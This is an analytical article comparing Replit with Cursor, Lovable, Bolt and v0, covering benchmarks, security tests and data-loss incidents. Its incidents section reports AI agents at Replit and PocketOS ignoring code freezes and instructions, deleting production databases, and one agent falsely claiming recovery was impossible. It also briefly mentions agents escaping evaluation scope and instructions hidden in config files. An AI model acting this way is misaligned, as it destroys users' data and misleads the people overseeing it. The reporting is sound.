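# Replit in the vibe-coding market: how it compares with Cursor, Lovable, Bolt and v0

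## What Replit, Cursor, Lovable, Bolt and v0 each do for the user

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what to build and accepting its code largely unread. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the phrase in a post on X on 2 February 2025 (O'Toole, 2025, in *Word*). He was working in Cursor, an editor for programmers. Karpathy wrote that he pressed "Accept All" on every change, no longer read the diffs (line-by-line lists of what the AI had altered) and pasted error messages back in without comment, and that the code grew beyond what he could easily follow (quoted in *Vibe Coding*, 2025, on Michael Tsai's blog).

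By 19 March, Willison (2025) was complaining that people used "vibe coding" for any code written with AI help, which gave a false impression of what careful AI-assisted programming could do. Bolt also used the term loosely when it announced its hosting service as a cure for vibe coding's "fatal flaw", meaning the extra accounts and subscriptions a customer had to arrange before an app could go live. Bolt's usage applies whether or not the customer reads the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, keeps Karpathy's meaning and recommends the method for disposable software with a limited audience, because the results often have problems with maintainability, correctness and security. Replit and its rivals, however, sell it for longer-lasting software such as online shops and booking services.

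### Four app builders and a code editor

For years, Replit was a website where anyone could write and run code in a browser. It now sells an agent, an AI model that plans and carries out steps by itself. Customers don't need to know how to program. They describe an application in plain English, and the agent writes it and sets up the database, hosting and deployment (putting the app on a server where other people can use it).

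Lovable, made by a Stockholm start-up, offers much the same to people who would rather not run servers. Bolt.new comes from StackBlitz, which had earlier found a way to run Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript on servers, inside a browser tab. According to Contrary Research, StackBlitz committed to the product in July 2024 and launched it that October. StackBlitz lists product managers, entrepreneurs, marketers, agencies and students among Bolt's intended users. Vercel, a web-hosting company, makes v0 and markets it to founders, designers and marketers as well as engineers.

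Replit, Lovable, Bolt and v0 are app builders, web products that turn a written request into a running application. Cursor, which began at the start-up Anysphere, is an AI code editor, a program in which developers edit their own code with AI help. Its typical customer already has a codebase and somewhere to run it, while an app builder's customer may have neither. The two kinds of product now overlap more than they did. Vercel's *FAQs* describes a February 2026 update that added a full code editor to v0 and let users import existing projects from GitHub, the code-hosting site.

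Replit's main selling point is that it handles every step from a user's request to a live app. Whether that makes the apps more reliable or safer, or wins customers, depends first on how many of those steps Replit actually handles and how many its competitors now handle too.

### A booking app on Replit

Replit's tutorials build an example app called Velocity, which rents out supercars. The builder describes the service and the agent writes the code. At first, anyone who opens the site can see every reservation, so the builder next asks for sign-in. The agent sets this up with Clerk, a login provider, puts the booking pages behind a sign-in screen and links each reservation to the customer who made it. Replit's *Add login* leaves the builder to test access control, the rules that decide which user may read or change which data, by opening two accounts in separate browser windows and checking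 that neither customer sees the other's bookings.

Until the app has a database, reservations still disappear when the page reloads. The agent creates one for the cars and bookings and adds a check against double-booking. While the app is being built, its data is stored in Helium, Replit's own database service. The live app's data is stored with Neon, an outside company that runs PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. According to Replit, the builder doesn't have to open a Neon account or paste in keys, the passwords that give one service access to another.

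Payments go through Stripe. The agent sets up a Stripe test account, then builds the checkout, the deposit, the later charge for the balance and the refund rule. Replit tells the builder to test all of it with Stripe's dummy card numbers, including one that Stripe always declines. Once everything works, the builder is told to connect a real Stripe account from the publishing screen.

According to Replit's *App Testing*, the agent can check some of its own work by opening the app in a real browser, clicking around as a user would and fixing what it finds broken. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025) introduced this feature in September 2025, along with autonomous runs of up to 200 minutes.

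Replit's *Publishing* shows one pane with the web address, the setting for who can open the app, the production database (the one with the live app's real data), uptime monitoring and a security scan. Replit says that when the builder presses Publish, it reserves the cloud resources, runs its security checks, packages the code and makes that package the live version. The agent cannot modify the production database, which Replit has kept separate from the development copy since an accident in July 2025. The published app is a snapshot of the project's files and runs on Replit's cloud, which Replit says is backed by Google Cloud.

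So Velocity depends on Replit, Neon, Clerk, Stripe and Google. "Running the whole stack" here means that the customer deals mostly with one company, which deals with the others for them. That is a useful service, but it is weaker than owning every layer and easier for a rival to copy.

### Who supplies the same parts elsewhere

The builder would notice little difference on Lovable. When someone asks for a feature that has to save data, Lovable switches on a built-in backend (the part of an app that stores information and works out of the visitor's sight), either automatically or after asking for approval. The backend runs on open-source software from the company Supabase, which combines a PostgreSQL database with login and file storage. Enabling any one of these sets up all three. Lovable also hosts the finished app.

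Bolt differs most in running the app inside the user's own browser during development, using StackBlitz's WebContainers technology, with nothing to install. This narrows the choice of languages, and Bolt's *Supported technologies* rules out backends in Python or PHP. For the live app, Bolt supplies hosting, a database, login, file storage and a Stripe connection. An owner who outgrows the built-in database can transfer it to a personal Supabase account, according to Bolt.

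v0 leads to Vercel. Vercel's *Deployments* describes a Publish button that sends the project to Vercel's servers, either directly or by way of GitHub. Vercel leaves the database to other companies: Vercel's *Databases* lists Neon, Supabase and Upstash as one-click connections. A v0 user would probably add login through Clerk, the same company that Replit uses for Velocity.

Cursor leaves all of this to the developer. Its cloud agents work on a repository (a project's code and its history) that an administrator has connected from a service such as GitHub or GitLab. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, each agent builds and tests the software in its own virtual machine, then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes. The host the developer has chosen handles putting the merged code on a server. For the booking app, the developer would choose a database, a login service and a host,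 then have the agent write the code that connects them.

The table is current as of late 2026. Replit lists Python, Java and C++ among the languages that run on its machines, and Lovable states the frameworks and export terms for its apps.

| | Replit | Lovable | Bolt | v0 | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code location | Project on Replit's servers | Lovable project, optional Git copy | Bolt project, running in the browser | v0 project, optional GitHub repository | Developer's own repository |
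| Database | Built in; Helium for development, Neon for the live app | Built in, on Supabase software | Built in, or the user's own Supabase | Neon, Supabase or another connected service | Developer's choice |
| Login | Clerk or Replit Auth | Built in | Built in | Clerk or another connected service | Developer's choice |
| Hosting | Replit, on Google Cloud | Lovable, or another host | Bolt, or Netlify | Vercel, or another host after export | Developer's choice |
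| Languages | JavaScript, Python, Java, C++ and others | JavaScript frameworks: TanStack Start, or React with Vite in older apps | JavaScript-based backends only | TypeScript, with Next.js and React | Whatever the repository uses |
| Code export | GitHub or ZIP file; administrators can block the ZIP | Git sync on all plans, ZIP on paid plans | GitHub or ZIP file | GitHub or code export | None needed |

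In early 2025, Replit would have differed more from the others in the database and hosting rows. Lovable launched its built-in backend on 29 September 2025, and C# Corner's *Lovable Launches Cloud and AI* (2025) presented it as a way to avoid managing multiple dashboards and keys. Bolt did the same, with Netlify and Supabase as partners. Vercel at first sent v0 users to its Marketplace to configure a database. Vercel's *v0 adds one-click integrations for email, auth, search, and databases* describes a later version, in which a card appears in the chat when an app needs an outside service, and v0 fills in the settings once the user has connected it.

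Browser testing no longer distinguishes Replit from Cursor either. Cursor's agents start the app, click through it and attach screenshots and videos to the pull request. Replit still differs from Lovable, Bolt and v0 in its choice of languages, though someone who never reads the code may not care which language it is in.

### Virtual machines and Missions

*Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein et al., November 2026), by three Replit engineers, describes how the company moved hundreds of millions of projects to a new kind of sandbox, the sealed environment in which a project's code runs.

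Replit's old sandboxes were containers. Containers keep programs apart but share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container get into the others. Each sandbox now runs in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualization features enforce the boundary. Full virtual machines usually start more slowly, so Replit keeps a pool of them running and attaches a customer's disk to one when needed. Work began in November 2025, and Replit was using the system internally by February.

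Abdulhussein gives the growing autonomy of agents as the reason, and cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents under evaluation reached systems outside their intended scope. Stronger isolation between projects limits what a misbehaving agent can do to Replit's machines or to other customers. It does not fix a booking app that shows one customer another's reservations, because that fault is in the app's own code. Three competitors also use some form of isolation. v0 has run its previews in lightweight virtual machines since February 2026, Cursor's cloud agents run in their own virtual machines, and Bolt's development environment runs in the user's browser.

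With Missions, which Replit (2026) announced on 17 November, the customer names a result and a budget instead of describing an app. Replit then coordinates a group of agents that plan, build, test and try again until they achieve the result. One suggested mission is to win a company's first ten paying enterprise customers. Missions starts that one by asking questions, such as whether a paid pilot counts.

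Replit's worked example is DataCat, an application-monitoring system that the company wanted to run in-house. The agents built its dashboards, alerts and request tracing in two days within a $3,000 budget, then tested it against performance and reliability targets. Replit's staff know what a monitoring system should do and could judge the result, so DataCat is not much evidence of how well Missions would work for a café owner who delegates a sales campaign. Cursor also lets developers run many agents in parallel. Missions adds coordination toward one goal, including work other than programming.

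### One supplier or several

The best illustration of what a single supplier saves comes from Replit's payments guide, which offers two routes to Stripe. With Replit's connector, the builder copies no keys: the agent sets up the test account, and the builder tries out the payments with dummy cards and then links a live account. With the builder's own keys, there is more to set up by hand:

- copy the test keys into the project's secret store
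- install a Stripe tool that forwards payment notices to the unfinished app, and save the signing secret it prints
- enter a second set of keys for the live app, register a separate address for live notices and publish again

A mistake at any step can leave a customer charged and the booking unconfirmed. That fault is hard to trace for someone who cannot read the code.

Keeping code and data with one supplier can also make recovery easier, because the owner of a broken app doesn't have to restore matching versions of each from separate companies. Replit will restore a production database deleted by mistake if the owner contacts support within seven days. But keeping everything together can make a single mistake more damaging. On Lovable, removing the built-in database permanently deletes its backups, along with the app's user accounts and stored files.

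An app hosted on Replit or Bolt can stop working because of the platform's own changes or limits. Under an older arrangement, a copy of a Replit app stayed connected to the original's database. Replit shut those shared databases down on 8 June 2026, and its documentation has instructions for owners whose published apps stopped working. On Bolt, a site that uses up its plan's hosting allowance goes offline to the public until the next billing cycle.

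Users who leave Replit can move their code easily, but nearly everything else takes more work. Railway, a rival host, tells customers to move their code through GitHub or a ZIP file, then transfer the settings and database separately. Superblocks' *Replit Migration* adds that secrets, stored files, the `.replit.app` address and sign-in through Replit Auth all stay behind. Both companies compete with Replit and gain when its users leave, but Replit confirms part of this, acknowledging that the database and web address do not copy over automatically even between two Replit accounts.

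Lovable promises that customers are never locked in, and the code it generates does run on other hosts, but the backend is harder to move. The only supported destinations are Supabase's paid service and a self-run copy of Supabase, and the owner has to move the files and set up authentication again by hand. Bolt lets users claim the database into a Supabase account, which looks like the easiest way to leave any of the app builders that have their own database. Replit has begun to offer a version that runs inside a customer's own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, which reduces the customer's dependence on Replit's servers but not on its software.

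## Tests that gave several tools the same task

If customers get better apps when one company supplies every part, tests that give several tools the same request should show it. The broadest test of whether the apps work is *App-Bench*, by AfterQuery, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In December 2025, AfterQuery had ten tools build the same six apps, including a hospital dashboard, a pharmacy system and a Bloomberg-style stock-market terminal.

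### Features that worked

App-Bench gave each tool a single request per app, listing 20 to 40 features, and no human corrections. The tool could ask for keys to outside services but nothing else. Each tool had three attempts at each app, and only the best counted. Two developers then tried each feature by hand and marked it as working or not.

Orchids, a smaller app builder, came first with 76.8% of the features working. v0 scored 64.9%, Bolt 53.6%, Replit 35.1%, Cursor 27.8% and Lovable 25.8%. Replit's built-in database gave it no visible advantage, since v0 leaves the database to other companies and still got nearly twice as many features working.

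The app builders were generally reliable at login and at saving and retrieving records. Much of the trouble occurred in apps with several kinds of user. The average score was 27.6% on the hospital dashboard and 65.4% on the stock-market terminal. Some apps offered no choice of role at sign-up, so every user had the same role. One app had separate home pages for different roles but switched between them every half second, regardless of who had logged in. AfterQuery doesn't name the tools behind these failures.

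Keeping the best of three attempts makes every tool look better, especially an erratic one. In AfterQuery's example, a tool gets 25 of 40 features working, then none, then 30, and scores 30. A customer who builds once might get the attempt where nothing works. But a real customer would point out what was broken and ask again, which the test didn't allow.

That rule probably hurt Cursor most, because its users are developers who correct the code as they go. Cursor was also running only one model, Composer 1, and its results depend heavily on the model. In *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026), the security company Endor Labs tested Cursor with several models on a different set of coding tasks. Cursor's functional score ranged from 31.8% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 84.4% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

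AfterQuery has some ties to the companies it ranked. Y Combinator's *AfterQuery* lists it in the start-up programme's Winter 2025 batch, which also included Orchids. Two of AfterQuery's founders studied at the University of Pennsylvania, as did both founders listed in Zero G Talent's *Orchids*. According to Sacra's *AfterQuery serves frontier labs and tech giants*, AfterQuery sells to every frontier AI lab in the United States, and its customers therefore include makers of other ranked tools.

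None of this is evidence that anyone bought a result, and Google's Gemini CLI scored zero. The link to Orchids is a reason to be somewhat cautious about first place, but it has no obvious bearing on the order of Replit, v0, Bolt, Cursor and Lovable. That order describes the products as they were in late 2025. Vercel's code-editor update to v0, for example, came two months later.

### Appearance and ease of use

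AfterQuery staff had already tested the appearance of the tools' output in August 2025. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) gave ten tools the same 30 requests and showed the results in pairs, without the tools' names, to 194 designers, web developers and other professionals. The voters chose which of the two they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and cast 4,075 votes in all. Orchids won this test too, and a founder cited the result at the product's launch (hunted.space, *Orchids*).

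| | Features working, App-Bench (December 2025) | Design votes won, UI-Bench (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 64.9% | 41.2% |
| Bolt | 53.6% | 48.9% |
| Replit | 35.1% | 38.9% |
| Cursor | 27.8% | not tested |
| Lovable | 25.8% | 54.8% |

Lovable had the best-looking pages of the four app builders but the fewest working features, while v0 was strong on function and weak on looks. The tests were four months apart, so product updates may explain some of the difference. Still, a customer who judges these tools by their demo pages could easily pick the wrong one.

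Replit ranked last of the ten tools on design in UI-Bench. But the margins of error are wide, and Replit's overlaps with v0's, Bolt's and, just barely, Lovable's. The requests also left out login, so UI-Bench doesn't measure how well the tools build an app's back end.

In September 2025, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues gave 96 requests to Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio, Google's app builder, for *From Prompt to Product* (2025). Members of the public then tried and judged the apps, first one at a time and then side by side.

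The apps received similar scores when rated individually. For ease of use, Replit's averaged 3.85 out of 5, Bolt's 3.81 and Firebase Studio's 3.68. The differences were larger when the apps were compared side by side. Firebase Studio's won 42.5% of their comparisons on ease of use, Bolt's 31.7% and Replit's 26.0%. Replit's also came last on trust, winning 22.7%, and on both measures of appearance.

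Ortiz and colleagues trust the paired results more, arguing that people struggle to rate an app with nothing to compare it to. That could explain why a small difference grew, but not why Firebase Studio went from the lowest score for ease of use to the highest.

The bigger problem for judging Replit is that the researchers copied the code out of each product and ran it on the cloud of Quome, a company that funded the study, employs its authors and generates apps itself. They manually attached a simple database to apps that expected one. An automated check found 213 of the 288 apps running there: 81 from Firebase Studio, 62 from Bolt and, by subtraction, 70 from Replit. Because the study left out the hosting and database that Replit's customers pay for, it can't show whether they help.

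### The code underneath

Customers who never read the code may still pay for its faults when the agent has to change it later. To compare that code, da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, had Lovable, v0 and Replit each build the same wildlife-spotting app three times. All nine apps date from May 2026 and came from the products' free plans. Da Mota checked them with SonarQube, a static-analysis program, which inspects code without running it and estimates how long each problem would take to fix. These are the totals for each tool's three apps:

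| | Lovable | v0 | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17,081 | 27,583 | 48,411 |
| Issues | 390 | 254 | 463 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 22.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Estimated repair time (minutes) | 3,771 | 941 | 1,688 |
| Repair minutes per 1,000 lines | 221 | 34 | 35 |
| Duplicated lines | 0% | 7% at most | about 60% |

Replit's app had the most issues of the three, with 463 to v0's 254, or 82% more. The rates per thousand lines of code were close, at 9.6 for Replit and 9.2 for v0. But Replit used 48,400 lines for the same request, 75% more than v0's 27,600, and well over half of Replit's code was duplicated. The totals are the fairer measure here because an owner has to maintain the whole app. Duplication also adds a risk, since an agent may fix a fault in one copy and leave it in the other.

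Lovable's apps need the most repair time on either measure, about four times as much as v0's in total, but nearly all of that comes from two of its three apps, at roughly 1,780 minutes each. SonarQube estimated 215 minutes for the third, the lowest of all nine apps in the study. More than half of Lovable's repair time is for breaking a single rule, against using functions their makers have marked as obsolete. With three apps per tool, one unusual result can change the ranking.

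SonarQube rated none of Replit's issues critical, compared with about 1% of Lovable's and v0's. But Replit had the largest share rated major, the next level down, at 46%. Nearly all the issues for all three tools were "code smells", or signs that code will be hard to maintain, so a critical rating here doesn't imply a security flaw.

Da Mota also cites earlier research in which developers fixed only 13% of the issues SonarQube raised, which suggests that many of those issues don't matter much. The study didn't test whether the apps worked, so an app with no reported issues could still fail to save the wildlife sightings its users entered.

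### Security flaws

In December 2025, Tenzai, an Israeli security start-up, had Cursor, Replit, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin each build a shop, a forum and a file-sharing site. The requests were identical for each tool and gave no security instructions. Tenzai looked for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone read, change or disrupt what they should not, by scanning the code and using AI hacking agents to attack the running apps. People verified every finding.

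SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in 15 apps. Tenzai's later summary for the security conference AppSec Day Israel 2026 gives 70. The blog xhack-net, summarizing Tenzai's original post, lists 13 each for Replit, Cursor and Codex, 14 for Devin and 16 for Claude Code. Replit and Cursor had no critical vulnerabilities, and Claude Code had the most.

The best and worst tools differ by only one vulnerability per app, which is too little to choose a tool by. Tenzai researcher Ori David said much the same in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, telling Holmes and McLaughlin that "we don't really have a winner." It is more telling that Replit and Cursor left the same number of vulnerabilities, because Replit supplies the whole stack and Cursor supplies none of it.

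All five agents avoided SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the app runs them. Tenzai also found no exploitable cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people open. Standard programming tools include defences against both attacks, and the agents used them.

The tools did worse where no ready-made defence exists. They made mistakes in access control when the rules were complicated, even though Tenzai says its requests spelled the rules out. Codex's shop app checked who owned an order only if the user had the shopper role, so anyone with another role could read it. Claude Code's app checked ownership before letting a logged-in user delete a product, but skipped the check for users who hadn't logged in.

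Business rules that people take for granted were missing too. Digital Today reported that every agent except Codex wrote code that accepted orders for negative quantities, which produced negative totals. The code from Replit, Cursor and Devin also accepted negative prices, and Replit's passed whatever price the user sent straight into the database. The owner of Velocity, the car-rental app in Replit's tutorials, might have to tell the agent to reject rentals with a negative number of days.

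All five agents also built a link-preview feature that attackers could use to make the server fetch any address, including private ones. Only one of the 15 apps limited repeated login attempts, and Tenzai's hacking agent got around the limit.

Tenzai later repeated its requests, adding general security instructions, a second agent that wrote security requirements before the build, and a security review by the coding agent afterwards. It reported that these additions fixed many of the security problems, but not all. In January, according to xhack-net, Tenzai had been more pessimistic, citing research in which similar prompts made little difference.

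Tenzai sells security testing, so it gains if customers believe that every tool needs it. But the faults it describes are specific, and a developer could check most of them in minutes. The study didn't include Lovable, Bolt or v0, so Replit's figure of 13 can't be compared with another app builder's.

### The model inside the product

*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) is Replit's own benchmark and doesn't compare Replit with other tools. The team works at Replit, Carnegie Mellon University and Georgian, an investment firm that joined Replit's August 2025 funding round and led the next one in March 2026. They wrote plain-English requirements based on apps that Replit's users had built. An automated tester then uses each finished app as a person would, for example by playing a party game.

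ViBench ranks AI models because the model is the part that Replit can swap. Vaezipoor writes in *Vibe Check* that Replit runs the benchmark about ten times a week to check performance and cost for its own production system. A score for Lovable wouldn't help with that, and few people would trust one from Replit and its investor.

In the published results, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, getting 46% of its apps fully right on the first try, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 42%. Adding a feature to a clean, existing app was easier than starting from nothing. But seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend code they had written themselves, which is what they usually have to do when a vibe coder returns with another request.

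By May 2026 the leading score on ViBench's public leaderboard was 87.8%, but it covers only new apps, and a larger set of them, so the apparent doubling isn't a like-for-like comparison. Tests by the company Vals AI measure the pace of improvement more cleanly. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gave each model up to five hours per app and had an AI agent click through the finished apps to test them. In March the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests. On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), 83.52%, and 38 of the 53 models listed had beaten March's best score.

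The two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. In March, an app passed a test if 90% of the steps worked, but since November every step has to work. Vals AI also added a second AI judge to discard failures caused by the tester. When it regraded existing apps under the new rules, all the scores fell, so the real improvement since March is probably larger than 22 points.

Every model in Vibe Code Bench works in the same open-source coding environment, with the same database software and payment service. The gains therefore come from the models, and any product that can use those models can benefit. A score from December 2025, such as Replit's 35.1%, is a poor guide to what Replit builds a year later. Replit's position relative to v0 may have changed less, but nobody has rerun App-Bench to check.

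Tran and colleagues found that models that opened their own apps in a browser more often during the build tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. Replit's agent has been able to test its work this way since September 2025, and Replit advertises the feature. The agent still scored only 35.1% in App-Bench three months later, though AfterQuery used default settings and doesn't say whether browser testing was on.

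### After the first build

The tests agree most on access rules. Login and ordinary record-keeping mostly work, but errors become more common when users have different rights. AfterQuery's graders found this in the hospital app, and Tenzai found it in the shop. Only Replit and a few other tools were in both tests.

The results also suggest, though less consistently, that Replit does not lead in what it builds from a first request. Its best result is its tie with a code editor for fewest vulnerabilities. Among app builders, it ranked behind v0 and Bolt on working features and last on looks.

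But all of these tests stop soon after the app is built. Nobody ran an app for six months with paying customers, changed a database table that already held their bookings, or tried to recover earlier data after a bad update. Replit's separate production database and its offer to restore a deleted one are meant for those situations. ViBench comes closest because it tests adding features, but no customer's data was at risk if the agent made a mistake.

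## Data loss and security failures in real use

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days vibe coding an app on Replit. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent queried the database, got empty results and ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

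The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. SaaStr got its data back. The Stack had little sympathy, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to roll a project back. Most of the details come from Lemkin, whose posts Fortune (2025) also relied on, but Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

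Lemkin stayed optimistic about vibe-coding tools, writing in a later post quoted by The Stack that they were all constantly getting better and were "gonna be awesome" in six to nine months. SaaStr was more cautious, recommending the tools to other companies for prototypes and non-critical apps.

### What Replit changed

Until then, a Replit app had one database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin hadn't realized. Masad said staff worked through the weekend to start separating the two. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as a beta release that month. The agent can now change only the development copy. This is Replit's strongest fix because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

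It doesn't stop every loss of live data, because publishing an update still applies changes in the database's structure to the production database. If the agent has renamed the column that holds customers' phone numbers, for example, Replit asks the builder to confirm the rename, and the phone numbers are lost if the builder doesn't. Replit flags risky changes, offers a trial run on a copy of the live data and waits for approval, but a builder who has never looked at the database may not know what they are approving.

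Users can also undo the separation. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user asked for the old arrangement back and another explained how to connect the live app to the development database. Replit's restriction presumably also doesn't protect data that an app stores with an outside service.

The second fix, Plan Mode, lets a user discuss changes with the agent without changing the code. Lemkin could have used it to keep talking to the agent during the freeze. SaaStr doubted that it amounted to a real code freeze, and the doubt seems fair. A user who returns to the agent's normal setting, now called Build mode according to Replit's announcement (excerpted on PulseAugur), has only written instructions to stop the agent from editing code.

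Replit also made restoring a project easier and gave the agent access to its documentation on recovery. The agent is now less likely to tell a customer that recoverable data is lost, though it could still be wrong. However, a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes. If SaaStr's app had been taking orders on its single database, a rollback could have erased orders placed after the checkpoint.

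### Lovable's exposed databases

Four months before the deletion, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, and his colleague Kody Low found a serious weakness in apps built with Lovable. Palmer told Lovable in his first email that he worked at Replit.

The weakness was in how Lovable's apps fetched data. They ran mostly in the visitor's browser, which queried the database directly using a key that every visitor received. This is safe only if the database has good row-level security, which is a set of rules for which rows each user may read or change. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) explains that if a table's rules were missing or loose, a stranger could edit the browser's request to fetch every row, such as every customer's reservations on a booking site instead of just one customer's.

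On 20 March 2025, Palmer used this method to get about 500 users' email addresses from Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. The next day he and Low ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's own showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of them, or 10.3%, had inadequate access rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) gives the number of projects as more than 170, but Palmer counted exactly 170. The script checked only home pages, so it may have missed other projects with the same problem.

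In May, Palmer went back to Linkable, removed the login information from a request and found that he could write to the database as well. He added a record marked "paid" without paying.

Replit had an obvious interest in publicizing a rival's flaw, but an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness and posted about it on 14 April.

Lovable's response was inconsistent. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the company first told Palmer there was no problem. In April it told users that sites built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human review for sensitive data. It also released a security scan, but Palmer found it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked.

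Palmer published the flaw on 29 May as CVE-2025-48757 in the public register of known vulnerabilities. Lovable then said its security was not yet as good as it wanted, but it still disputes the entry. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw 9.3, or critical.

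Lovable's position is hard to defend for a product sold to people who can't program. Masad argued at the time that a tool that makes publishing easy "should also make it hard to accidentally expose sensitive data."

Lovable had another failure in 2026, this time in its own platform. The Next Web reported that it left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days. The code and data of public projects were meant to be visible, as the security company Halborn explains, but customers' chats with the AI were not. People paste passwords and keys into those chats when trying to fix an error.

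### Cursor, Bolt and Vercel

The closest parallel to Lemkin's case happened in Cursor. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups.

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into mismatched login details. It tried to solve the problem by itself and sent a single delete command to Railway, PocketOS's host. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

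In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an AI agent deleted his company's database and its backups. He blamed Railway more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's system deleted the data without requiring confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Its access keys also had such broad permissions that an agent working in staging could reach production.

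Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar announcement.

These two deletions are the best evidence that running the whole stack can make apps safer. Both agents ignored written instructions, so protection had to come from limits on what they could access. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so it could block the agent from live data for all its customers at once. At PocketOS, that protection depended on how Crane and Railway had set up the access keys. But Replit's control of the agent and the database had also given the agent a direct route to Lemkin's live data, which Replit closed only after the deletion.

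Cursor has also patched several flaws in the editor itself, including one that let an attacker keep running code remotely, according to The Next Web. Researchers at Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide malicious instructions in the configuration files that Cursor's agent reads.

The Next Web reports that Bolt projects start with row-level security switched off. A Bolt app that keeps private data in its database could have the same problem as the 170 Lovable projects unless the agent or the customer turns the protection on and writes suitable rules.

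Vercel's 2026 incident was an ordinary break-in. The attackers compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, then took over the employee's Google account and from there got into Vercel's internal systems. They decrypted customers' environment variables, settings that often hold an app's database passwords and keys to other services. Customers can mark these variables as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, and Vercel (2026) says the attackers got only unmarked ones.

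Vercel says the theft affected a limited number of customers, and it closed the incident on 16 October. Trend Micro says the intrusion began around June 2024. Because v0 publishes to Vercel, owners of v0 apps could have been among the victims, but Vercel doesn't say whether any were.

### Public apps with private data

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that a scan by Red Access, an Israeli security company, had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit, Netlify and the app builder Base44. About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Axios opened several of the exposed apps, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's customer-service conversations. The article does not break down the figures by tool.

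Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the web addresses they needed to investigate. Masad replied that Replit's users choose whether an app is public or private and can change the setting with one click.

That was not true for every customer, because Replit had limited private publishing to its Pro and Enterprise plans. Customers on the Core and Starter plans could add a login to the app itself but couldn't put the whole app behind a Replit sign-in. On 8 May, the day after the Axios report, Replit announced that they could use private publishing too. The announcement didn't mention the report. Masad's argument against Lovable a year earlier applies to Replit too: a company that makes publishing easy should also make it easy to keep an app private.

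Most of these cases have more than one cause:

| Case | Platform or host | Agent or generated code | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion, 2025 | One database for testing and live use | Agent ignored the freeze and deleted data | Assumed that the databases were separate |
| Lovable CVE, 2025 | Browser access to the database, without safe defaults | Access rules missing or too loose | Published without checking the rules |
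| Lovable exposure, 2026 | Flaw in Lovable's own systems | None reported | May have pasted keys into chats |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | Railway asked for no confirmation and kept backups with live data | Cursor's agent ignored written instructions | Left a powerful key within the agent's reach |
| Vercel break-in, 2026 | Attackers entered through an employee's account | None reported | Left some keys unmarked as sensitive |
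| Red Access scan, 2026 | Some tools made apps public by default; Replit restricted private publishing | Not reported | Put company data in public apps |

Lovable appears most often, but that doesn't make it the least safe product, because the rate of leaks also depends on how many apps each company hosts. Aikido, a security company that works with Lovable, puts the number of Lovable projects at about 25 million. Even if all 5,000 of Red Access's sensitive finds were Lovable's, they would be 0.02% of that total.

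That percentage would be misleading too, because many projects never go live or hold any private data. A fair comparison needs the number of live apps with private data on each service, and none of the scans includes it. Apps built with Cursor are even harder to count, because users choose their own hosts and a leak may never be traced to Cursor. Palmer's 10.3% is a proper rate, but it covers only one showcase in March 2025, and Palmer reports no equivalent scan of Replit's apps.

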